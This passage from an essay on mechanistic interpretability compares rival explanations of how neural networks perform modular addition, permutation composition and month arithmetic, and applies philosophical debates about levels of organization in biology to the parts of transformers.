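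The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying coordinates because $\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$. The "pizza" algorithm only averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, half their sum. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock, but 7 + 9 also equals 4 on the clock. So the network can get the sum from the midpoint's direction if it treats opposite directions alike.

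A midpoint is closer to the centre when the two points are further apart, which makes the pizza's signal weaker. The four pairs below all add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock:

| Pair | Strength of signal, clock | Strength of signal, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 1 | 0 |

Networks can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, but the pattern is still visible inside them. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. They found networks of both kinds, and some that ran both algorithms in parallel. Small changes to the design or training could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. The two accounts conflict when someone offers both for the same part of the same network, but here researchers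 can test which one is correct.

Both kinds of network also fit a coarser description, in which each circle gives higher scores to answers near the true sum and the network adds up these scores. McCracken and colleagues argue for something similar in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Such a description can be correct and still not predict which pairs of numbers a particular network will do worse on.

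### Matrices and cosets

A related dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. Given two ways of rearranging five objects, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, instead found neurons that respond to *cosets*, which are sets of permutations such as "all those that send object 1 to position 3".

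An example with three objects shows how the same neuron could support both accounts. Each of the six permutations corresponds to a way of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself, which we can write as a two-by-two matrix. If the triangle's centre is at height 0 and object 1 starts at the top corner, at height 1, the other two corners are at height −0.5. A neuron that records the height of object 1 after the permutation would then output 1 for the two permutations that leave object 1 where it is and −0.5 for the other four. This number is an entry of the matrix, and it also shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset.

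The accounts are compatible up to this point but differ on whether the network multiplies matrices next. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure that connects the two accounts. In their description, the matrices shuffle a finite set of vectors, much as the permutations above shuffle the corners of a triangle.

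They tested their description by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, with less computation than running the network on every input. For 45% of the networks they trained on five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. The new account is therefore more complete, but it still leaves out something important about many of the networks.

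### How Llama counts months

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, from May 2026, examines a similar question in a full language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's evidence suggests that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and only later converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, and moving around that circle would be a natural way to find the answer.

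The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the sum, in layer 18. When they copied this part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers when copied into ordinary sums. If the model had already reduced the sum to a position on a circle of twelve months, that difference would have been lost.

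They also looked for the circle itself and couldn't reliably find it at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had begun to form its answer. This is weaker evidence, since their search might have missed a circle stored in another form.

The modular account is partly right. The sum determines the month (a sum of 14 gives month 2), so the month is a coarsening of the sum. As long as we ask only about months, we can merge 9 and 21 without losing anything except the model's errors. We can't merge them once we allow interventions that move the sum into an ordinary addition problem, because 9 and 21 then have different effects. Whether the coarser variable is acceptable therefore depends on which interventions we allow.

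The sum itself also contains incomparable variables. The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that fall into groups, each handling a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 2 numbers gives the parity of the sum, and one that repeats every 5 gives its remainder after division by 5. Together these determine the last digit, as parity and remainder did for the counter. The researchers had to amplify such patterns tenfold when editing them to change the model's answer, so the later layers may also use other information.

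### What each remedy would rule out

One of several proposed ways to reduce the number of acceptable explanations is to allow only linear maps. This would exclude lookup tables and the recoding of Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit, since no linear map can turn two bits into a bit that records whether they are equal. In the largest Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that the fit with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as we would hope. But the fit sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

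Requiring linear maps would not rule out the XOR network's 159 mappings, because those use plain neurons. Linear maps also allow parasite features. In the terms of the later paper by Sutter and colleagues, a parasite feature joins the input side of one direction, which registers something about the input, to the output side of another, which affects the answer. The requirement could also exclude true explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, which no linear map can separate. They know of no such case in a pretrained language model.

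Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out circuits with unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also depends on which building blocks we allow. XOR takes several gates to build from AND, OR and NOT, but only one if XOR is itself a gate. Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. If a network follows a simple algorithm on every input but one, we can add an exception to match it exactly, or keep the simple algorithm and treat the network's output on that input as a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simple version may explain more.

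Testing explanations on new inputs is more demanding. The maps that had aligned an algorithm with untrained Pythia models failed this test when the names changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. But new inputs can't distinguish between explanations of the XOR network, which has only four inputs apart from noise. They also wouldn't expose every parasite. In the imagined model with an idle gender neuron, the false link between gender and verbs would still work on new sentences.

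Another proposal is that an explanation should account for every component, including those it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest this as a way to bring current tests closer to the full theory of causal abstraction. This requirement would count against a circuit that omits a neuron with a real effect in the intact network, and it would expose the idle gender neuron and the idle check. The proofs by Wu and colleagues show how much this can achieve, since earlier accounts that seemed convincing gave no useful guarantee. But if we required a separate variable for every component, no abstraction would be left. The algorithm for comparing two pairs of bits would fail that stricter test because it has no variables for the second hidden layer.

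In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this line of thought furthest. They argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, its *ur-explanation*, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations they give match the network's at each layer. This would rule out a pizza account of a clock network, even if the account and the network gave the same answers. It would still allow more than one abstraction, however. The counter has only one complete description, but the descriptions that mention only its parity or only its remainder are both true. An explanation that mentions only parity also gives no activations to compare until someone supplies a map, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

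The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need to choose between explanations that do this equally well. The comparison is slightly imperfect because physicists can usually convert one formulation into the other, so the two are more like translations of each other than rival algorithms.

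Accepting both explanations is clearly right for parity and remainder, and for the matrix entry and the coset. It is risky when the explanations have agreed only on the interventions tried so far. For example, we can describe Llama as moving around a circle or as adding ordinary numbers, and both accounts predict the same answers to questions about months. Someone who treated them as interchangeable could not predict what happens when the model's sum for "six months after August" is inserted into an ordinary addition problem.

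## Arguments against levels in biology, applied to networks

Parity and remainder show that the descriptions of one system need not form a single sequence from fine to coarse. Philosophers of biology have long argued about whether the parts of things form a single sequence. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Things at each level are made of things from the level below.

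Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, explains that Oppenheim and Putnam used levels to order the steps by which the other sciences would be reduced to physics. They hoped that physics would eventually account for everything those sciences study, but a direct reduction of psychology to physics seemed implausible. They therefore expected psychology to be reduced to biology, biology to chemistry, and chemistry to physics.

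Few philosophers still accept that everything in nature fits into a single hierarchy of levels. Microchips, glaciers and neutron stars have no obvious place in one, and it is unclear what we would learn by deciding whether a glacier is at a higher or lower level than a brain. Even some biological structures are hard to place, such as a synapse, which is neither a cell nor a part of one.

William Wimsatt proposed a looser picture in 1976, and Craver discusses two of his diagrams. One is a tree that grows from subatomic particles and branches towards astronomical objects, societies and ecosystems, because these consist of different things. The other is a graph that plots regularity against size. Wimsatt conjectured that things behave most predictably at certain sizes, so the graph has a high peak at single atoms and lower, broader peaks at larger sizes. On this picture, levels are the peaks,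 which would arise because things of similar size mostly interact with each other and respond to the same forces.

The two diagrams are inconsistent, because large animals come after small ones on the size axis but are not made of them. Craver adds that nobody has tested the conjecture about waves and that exceptions are easy to find. For example, a five-millimetre louse can cling to a thirteen-metre whale, and a planet holds the molecules of its atmosphere. He also suspects that peaks of predictability may reflect what humans find easy to predict.

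### The parts list of a transformer

These works are about nature, and none of them applies its arguments to transformers, so the applications to networks that follow are extrapolations. They are worth making because engineers write a complete list of a transformer's parts before it exists, and biologists have no such list for the systems they study.

General statements about types of part have many exceptions in biology. Some animals, for example, have no organs. Such statements hold without exception in GPT-2 small because its 12 layers have the same design. Every layer contains attention heads and MLP neurons, with 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in total.

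The parts are also nested. If we treat each part as a set of weights, then for any two parts $A$ and $B$,

$$A \cap B = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad A \subseteq B \quad\text{or}\quad B \subseteq A$$

Two parts of a transformer either share no weights or one contains the other. So one common objection to a ladder of levels, that nature isn't made of uniform types of parts, fails for this architecture. But the architecture is a tree rather than a ladder, because heads and neurons are on separate branches. The residual stream isn't on the tree because, like a synapse, it connects parts without being inside any of them.

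Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to explain what happens at each level by what happens at the level below, not just to list what each level contains. A list of a network's architectural parts helps with this only if it includes the parts that the explanation needs.

Wimsatt's waves, which picture levels as peaks of regularity at certain sizes, fit a transformer less well than the tree of parts does. Parts of similar size don't tend to interact only with each other, because heads and neurons read from and write to the same residual stream, so one neuron can change where a later head attends. Regularity also doesn't clearly peak at an architectural part, because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Anyone with the weights can calculate every activation exactly, so a peak could only concern how easily people understand the network. Craver suspected the same of peaks in nature.

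### Orderings that disagree

Angela Potochnik's objection is that "level" covers several orderings that people expect to agree. In 2012 she and the ecologist Brian McGill argued that scientists and philosophers draw broad conclusions from levels, for instance about causes and explanations, that mostly turn out to be false. Her later chapter, Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, goes through six orderings: composition, size, speed, mechanism, realization and abstraction. She gives examples of how they come apart:

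- An elephant and a particle of waste can both be parts of one ecosystem, so parts of the same whole can differ enormously in size.
- The solder in an old water pipe deforms very slowly, but the failure of the whole water system that results is sudden. The small process is slow and the large one is fast.
- A fish's camouflage depends on its surroundings and its predators as well as its body, so the things that realize a property need not be parts of the thing that has it.
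- We can describe an elephant or an ion in as much or as little detail as we like, so abstraction doesn't follow any of the other orderings.

Potochnik then asks whether any one of the orderings could define levels on its own. It would have to let us compare different things, such as an organ in one animal with a cell in another. Composition doesn't allow this. If every part of a whole is one level below it, a sodium ion changes level when it moves from a salt solution into an elephant. If only certain kinds of part count, such as organs for animals, then animals without organs need a different set of levels. Potochnik finds that all the orderings have this problem. They show how things nest inside each other, but not which levels in one nested hierarchy correspond to which levels in another.

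Her orderings come apart in a transformer too. Even size is ambiguous, as we can see by comparing a head, a neuron and a feature in GPT-2 small (leaving out a few small terms called biases):

| Measure | Attention head | MLP neuron | Feature direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of its own | 196,608 | 1,536 | none |
| Dimensions of the stream it covers | up to 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Entries of the stream it can involve | 768 | 768 | 768 |

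A head is 128 times as big as a neuron when measured by weights, 64 times as big by dimensions, and no bigger by entries. A feature is as big as a neuron by two of these measures and has no size by the third.

Smaller things don't always change faster than larger ones either. Potochnik notes that a set of genes evolves far more slowly than an organism expresses the trait those genes affect. Similarly, weights are the smallest parts of a transformer, but they change only during training, while the activations of whole layers change with every token.

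Potochnik's argument fails for a network's architecture but applies to parts sorted by what they do. The architecture has no counterpart to the sodium ion, because each attention head belongs to a single block. Induction Heads are a counterpart among functional parts. Two of them help GPT-2 small to complete names, but heads of this type are best known for continuing sequences that have already appeared in the text. If we treat "find the repeated name" as one component of name completion, the Induction Heads are two steps below that task, but they may be only one step below continuing a sequence.

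Potochnik and McGill suggested a modest substitute for levels, "quasi-levels", which are ranges of scale in which different causes dominate. For example, where a species spreads depends mostly on chance over a few metres, on other species over about a kilometre, on habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and on climate over distances approaching the size of a continent. These boundaries hold only for that phenomenon, and ecologists have to discover the causes before they can draw the boundaries.

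A researcher could look for something similar in a language model by measuring which attention heads matter most when the useful information is one word back, a few sentences back or several pages back. They might find sharp boundaries, gradual changes or no pattern. The architecture doesn't guarantee that any boundaries would fall between layers.

### What is at the same level?

Eronen argues specifically against levels of mechanism, which he considers the best available account of levels. His example is the retina, where rod cells and cone cells both respond to light. Neither is part of the other, so they seem to be at the same level. A rod cell also contains sodium channels. Blocking a channel changes how the retina responds, and shining light on the retina changes what the channel does, so the channel passes the test for being a component of the whole retinal mechanism.

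If every component counts, a sodium channel in a rod cell is at the same level as an entire cone cell, since neither is part of the other. Eronen calls this result absurd, and it is the same puzzle that Darden raised.

The alternative is to count only *direct* components, those that are not inside another component. Rods and cones are then at the same level, and the channel is not. But a channel in a rod can then never be at the same level as a channel in a cone, even though the two are of the same type and do the same job. Components of different components may also interact, and it seems odd that they could not share a level.

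Almost the same dilemma arises for transformers. Suppose the group of S-Inhibition Heads and the group of Name Mover Heads are two components of the mechanism that completes a name. If indirect components count too, a single S-Inhibition Head is at the same level as the whole group of Name Mover Heads. If only direct components count, an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover Head are never at the same level, even though both are attention heads and the S-Inhibition Head changes where the Name Mover Head attends.

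Placing all 144 heads in the parts list at "the level of heads" groups them by type, and so includes heads that do nothing for the behaviour in question. Eronen finds the same usage in a neuroscience textbook, where a section on how nerve cells differ most "at the molecular level" covers molecules in cells throughout the nervous system, not the components of one mechanism. For a transformer, we can say "among the heads" instead.

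Eronen proposes to replace levels with two notions, composition and scale. Composition covers the relation between a channel and the rod cell it is part of. Scale handles cases that composition can't. For example, a rod cell can release glutamate, and it can affect the next cell along, a bipolar cell. Glutamate isn't a component of the bipolar cell, but it is much smaller, which is why we might want to place it at a lower level. Eronen had already argued in *No Levels, No Problems* (2013) that neuroscientists need only these two notions to analyse apparent causation from wholes to parts.

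Composition applies easily to networks. Scale needs more care, because a cell is larger than a molecule by any ordinary measure, but an attention head is larger than a neuron only by some measures. A researcher who replaces "higher level" with "larger" therefore has to say what they are counting.

Eronen also doubts that scientists need the word "level". He searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* for "cellular level" and found it in 572 of about 16,500 articles, or less than 3.5%. This is weak evidence, because authors can rely on the idea without using that phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) reports that references to levels are prominent in the life sciences, including in the latest research articles. How often scientists use the word also doesn't show whether they mean the same thing by it.

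### Craver's case for keeping levels

Craver agrees with much of this, but he thinks giving up the word "level" is as hopeless as giving up metaphors of weight. He also thinks scientists rely on a real hierarchy whenever they explain how something works in terms of its parts, and how those parts work in terms of their own parts.

In *Defending Levels*, Craver calls the wish to eliminate levels an overreaction to a real problem and recommends a "principled pluralism". Scientists talk of levels when they explain phenomena by organised parts, when they describe one system from different points of view, as Marr did, and when they group research by the size of the things it studies. He thinks the first two uses are helpful and has doubts about the third.

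In 2025 Craver published "Defending levels by trading waves for trees" in *Synthese*. The title recalls Wimsatt's two diagrams, and *Levels* had already given the reasons for preferring the tree. A tree branches because different wholes have different parts, which makes levels local. The waves run through all of nature and depend on a conjecture about size that may be false.

Craver thinks even the tree is too general, because it relates types of thing. He warns against sliding from a claim about one pyramidal cell and its hippocampus to the claim that pyramidal cells are below hippocampi, and from there to the claim that cells are below organs. Each step looks harmless but brings back more of the ladder of levels. Some pyramidal cells are outside the hippocampus, and the claim about cells and organs would put a hippocampal cell below a kidney.

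The same unwarranted generalisation is easy to make about networks. A particular head may be below a model's completion of names, but it doesn't follow that heads in general are below circuits, because a head that does nothing for names is not below the circuit that completes them. The generalisation is more tempting here than in biology because every head really is part of a layer. That is a fact about the architecture, however, and doesn't show which heads contribute to what.

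Craver's defence works for networks as long as claims about levels are limited to the mechanism for one behaviour. But in making it, Craver concedes most of what his critics want. Eronen accepts the word "level" for the direct components of a mechanism, provided it means nothing more. He and Craver would draw the same diagram of the retina, and they differ mainly over whether it shows "levels".

### Is there a fact about the hierarchy?

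*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* raises a different worry about local levels, arguing that two views Craver seems to hold are incompatible. *Hierarchy realism* is the view that once we have specified a mechanism, there is a fact about how it divides into components, their components, and so on. *Function perspectivalism* is the view that what a thing is for depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

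The ancient physician Galen thought the heart separated clean blood from blood carrying waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey, in the seventeenth century, thought the heart was a pump and picked out its muscles instead. Each man counted different parts as components because he assigned the heart a different function. The paper's argument is that if functions depend on our interests, then so do components and the levels they form.

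This argument proves less than it seems to, because our interests can determine which question we ask without determining its answer. In the small network that compares two pairs of bits, whether neuron $M_3$ matters depends on whether we ask about the exact output or only the network's answer. We choose which to ask about, but our choice doesn't change what ablating $M_3$ does to either. The argument does count against the view that a network has one hierarchy of functional parts regardless of what we ask about it.

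A single question that led to two conflicting hierarchies would be a harder problem. The paper's example is *ephaptic coupling*, in which an electric field affects when a neuron fires. Suppose neuron A sends a signal across a synapse to neuron B. They interact directly, which seems to put them at the same level. But A also belongs to a large group of neurons that together produce a field, and the field affects B. The field therefore seems to be at B's level, and A seems to be below that level because it is one of the field's sources. A is then both at B's level and below it. Neuroscientists still debate how much such fields matter in a healthy brain, but the puzzle arises if the fields matter at all.

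Transformers have a close analogue in normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block reads it. A simplified version divides the stream by its length. Suppose head A writes 3 along one axis, other heads together write 4 along another, and a later head B reads only the first axis. The stream has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so B receives 3/5, or 0.6. If the other heads write 8 instead, B receives about 0.35, although the value on the axis it reads is still 3. B therefore responds both to A's output and to a length that A and the other heads produce together.

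The contradiction depends on a rule that things that interact causally must be at the same level. The paper attributes this rule to most philosophers of mechanisms, and Craver and Bechtel's denial that causation crosses levels supports it. But Craver's definition in *Levels* doesn't need the rule. That definition puts A below the group's joint activity, which includes A's activity, but not below B, because A is not a part of B. The example refutes the rule in both brains and transformers, but doesn't undermine the local part-whole relation.

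A hierarchy realist could also reject perspectivalism and look for functions in a system's history. On some accounts, a heart is for pumping because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to survive, and other selective processes, such as learning, can give things functions in the same way. A network's training would be a natural candidate for such a process, so we could say that an attention head is for whatever it did that improved the model's predictions.

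The drawback is that two identical systems can then have different functions. If training happened to produce the same weights that Geiger and colleagues set by hand, the two networks' neurons would have different histories, yet every ablation and interchange intervention would give the same result in both. A head's history might explain why it is there, but it can't settle how the finished network works.

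### Functional parts that cut across the architecture

There are at least three reasons to expect that functional parts are not always architectural parts or nested groups of them. If they were, the parts list would settle many of these disputes.

Features can spread over many neurons, as in the network that learned to compare shapes. If two variables use the same neurons, neither has its own separate part of the network. The weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues found similarly span multiple attention heads.

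Another argument is that one part can serve several behaviours. Suppose heads 1, 2 and 3 complete names and heads 3 and 4 continue repeated phrases. The two circuits share head 3, but neither contains the other, so they break the nesting condition that the architecture meets. Each circuit may still have its own internal hierarchy, but we can't combine the two into a single tree, because head 3 would need to be on two branches.

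Residual connections let a head act directly on any later layer. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, of which only 11 are adjacent. Every layer has the same number of heads, so five-sixths of the possible direct connections between heads in different layers skip at least one layer. Many of these connections may be too weak to matter. Still, a mechanism can consist of a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9 with nothing in between, so a block of consecutive layers need not be a functional part.

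These examples show that the two divisions can differ, but not how much they differ in a typical model. For heads, a fairly simple way to measure this would be to find circuits for many behaviours, count the heads that each pair of circuits shares, and compare that count with chance. If one circuit has 26 of the 144 heads and another has 20, two random sets of those sizes would share 26 × 20 / 144, or about 3.6 heads on average. Sharing 15 would suggest that the behaviours use common machinery. The researcher would also need to check whether the shared heads do the same thing in both circuits.

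How closely a network's functional parts match its architectural parts probably depends on training as well as architecture. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, single neurons and heads had recognisable functions, even though the models were still transformers with residual connections. Sparse training seems to have brought the functional parts closer to the architectural ones, so the mismatch in ordinary models is a matter of degree.

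### Writing "part of" and "coarser than"

If "level" causes this much trouble, researchers could stop using the word. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, a 2022 conference abstract, explores dropping it in science and philosophy, except in very specific uses. The abstract notes Craver's earlier objection that policing metaphors is impractical. He is probably right, but researchers can still choose clearer words in their own papers.

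We can replace "at a higher level, these heads copy the name" with either "together, these heads copy the name" or "leaving out the details of their vectors, these heads copy the name". Readers can then expect experiments on the heads as a group for the first version, and a map from activations to a variable such as "name copied" for the second.

The clearest loss from dropping the word "level" is a convenient way to refer to both relations at once. Merging $L_1$ and $L_2$ in the small network gives a coarser description and also picks out a larger part, and we would have to state these separately. "Level" also suggests a general ranking, which neither phrase does, but no such ranking exists.

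Some philosophers value the word "level" as a guide to research. Potochnik reports that Brooks and Eronen defended it in 2018, arguing that it helps scientists structure problems, for example by prompting them to look at another level when they are stuck. Eronen had earlier been a critic. Potochnik replies that scientists can look at parts, wholes or new methods without assuming that nature has levels. Her reply seems even stronger for networks, where "look at a lower level" could mean opening up a head, adding variables to an algorithm or moving to an earlier layer.

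The replacement terms can be ambiguous too. "Part of" may mean only that one thing is inside another, as Spike's front quarter is inside Spike. A researcher who means a component should name the behaviour, as in "this head is part of the mechanism that completes names". A researcher who uses "coarser than" should give the map between the two descriptions and the interventions it covers, because "return the maximum" is a coarser version of both compare-and-pick and an algorithm that adds half the gap between two numbers to their average.
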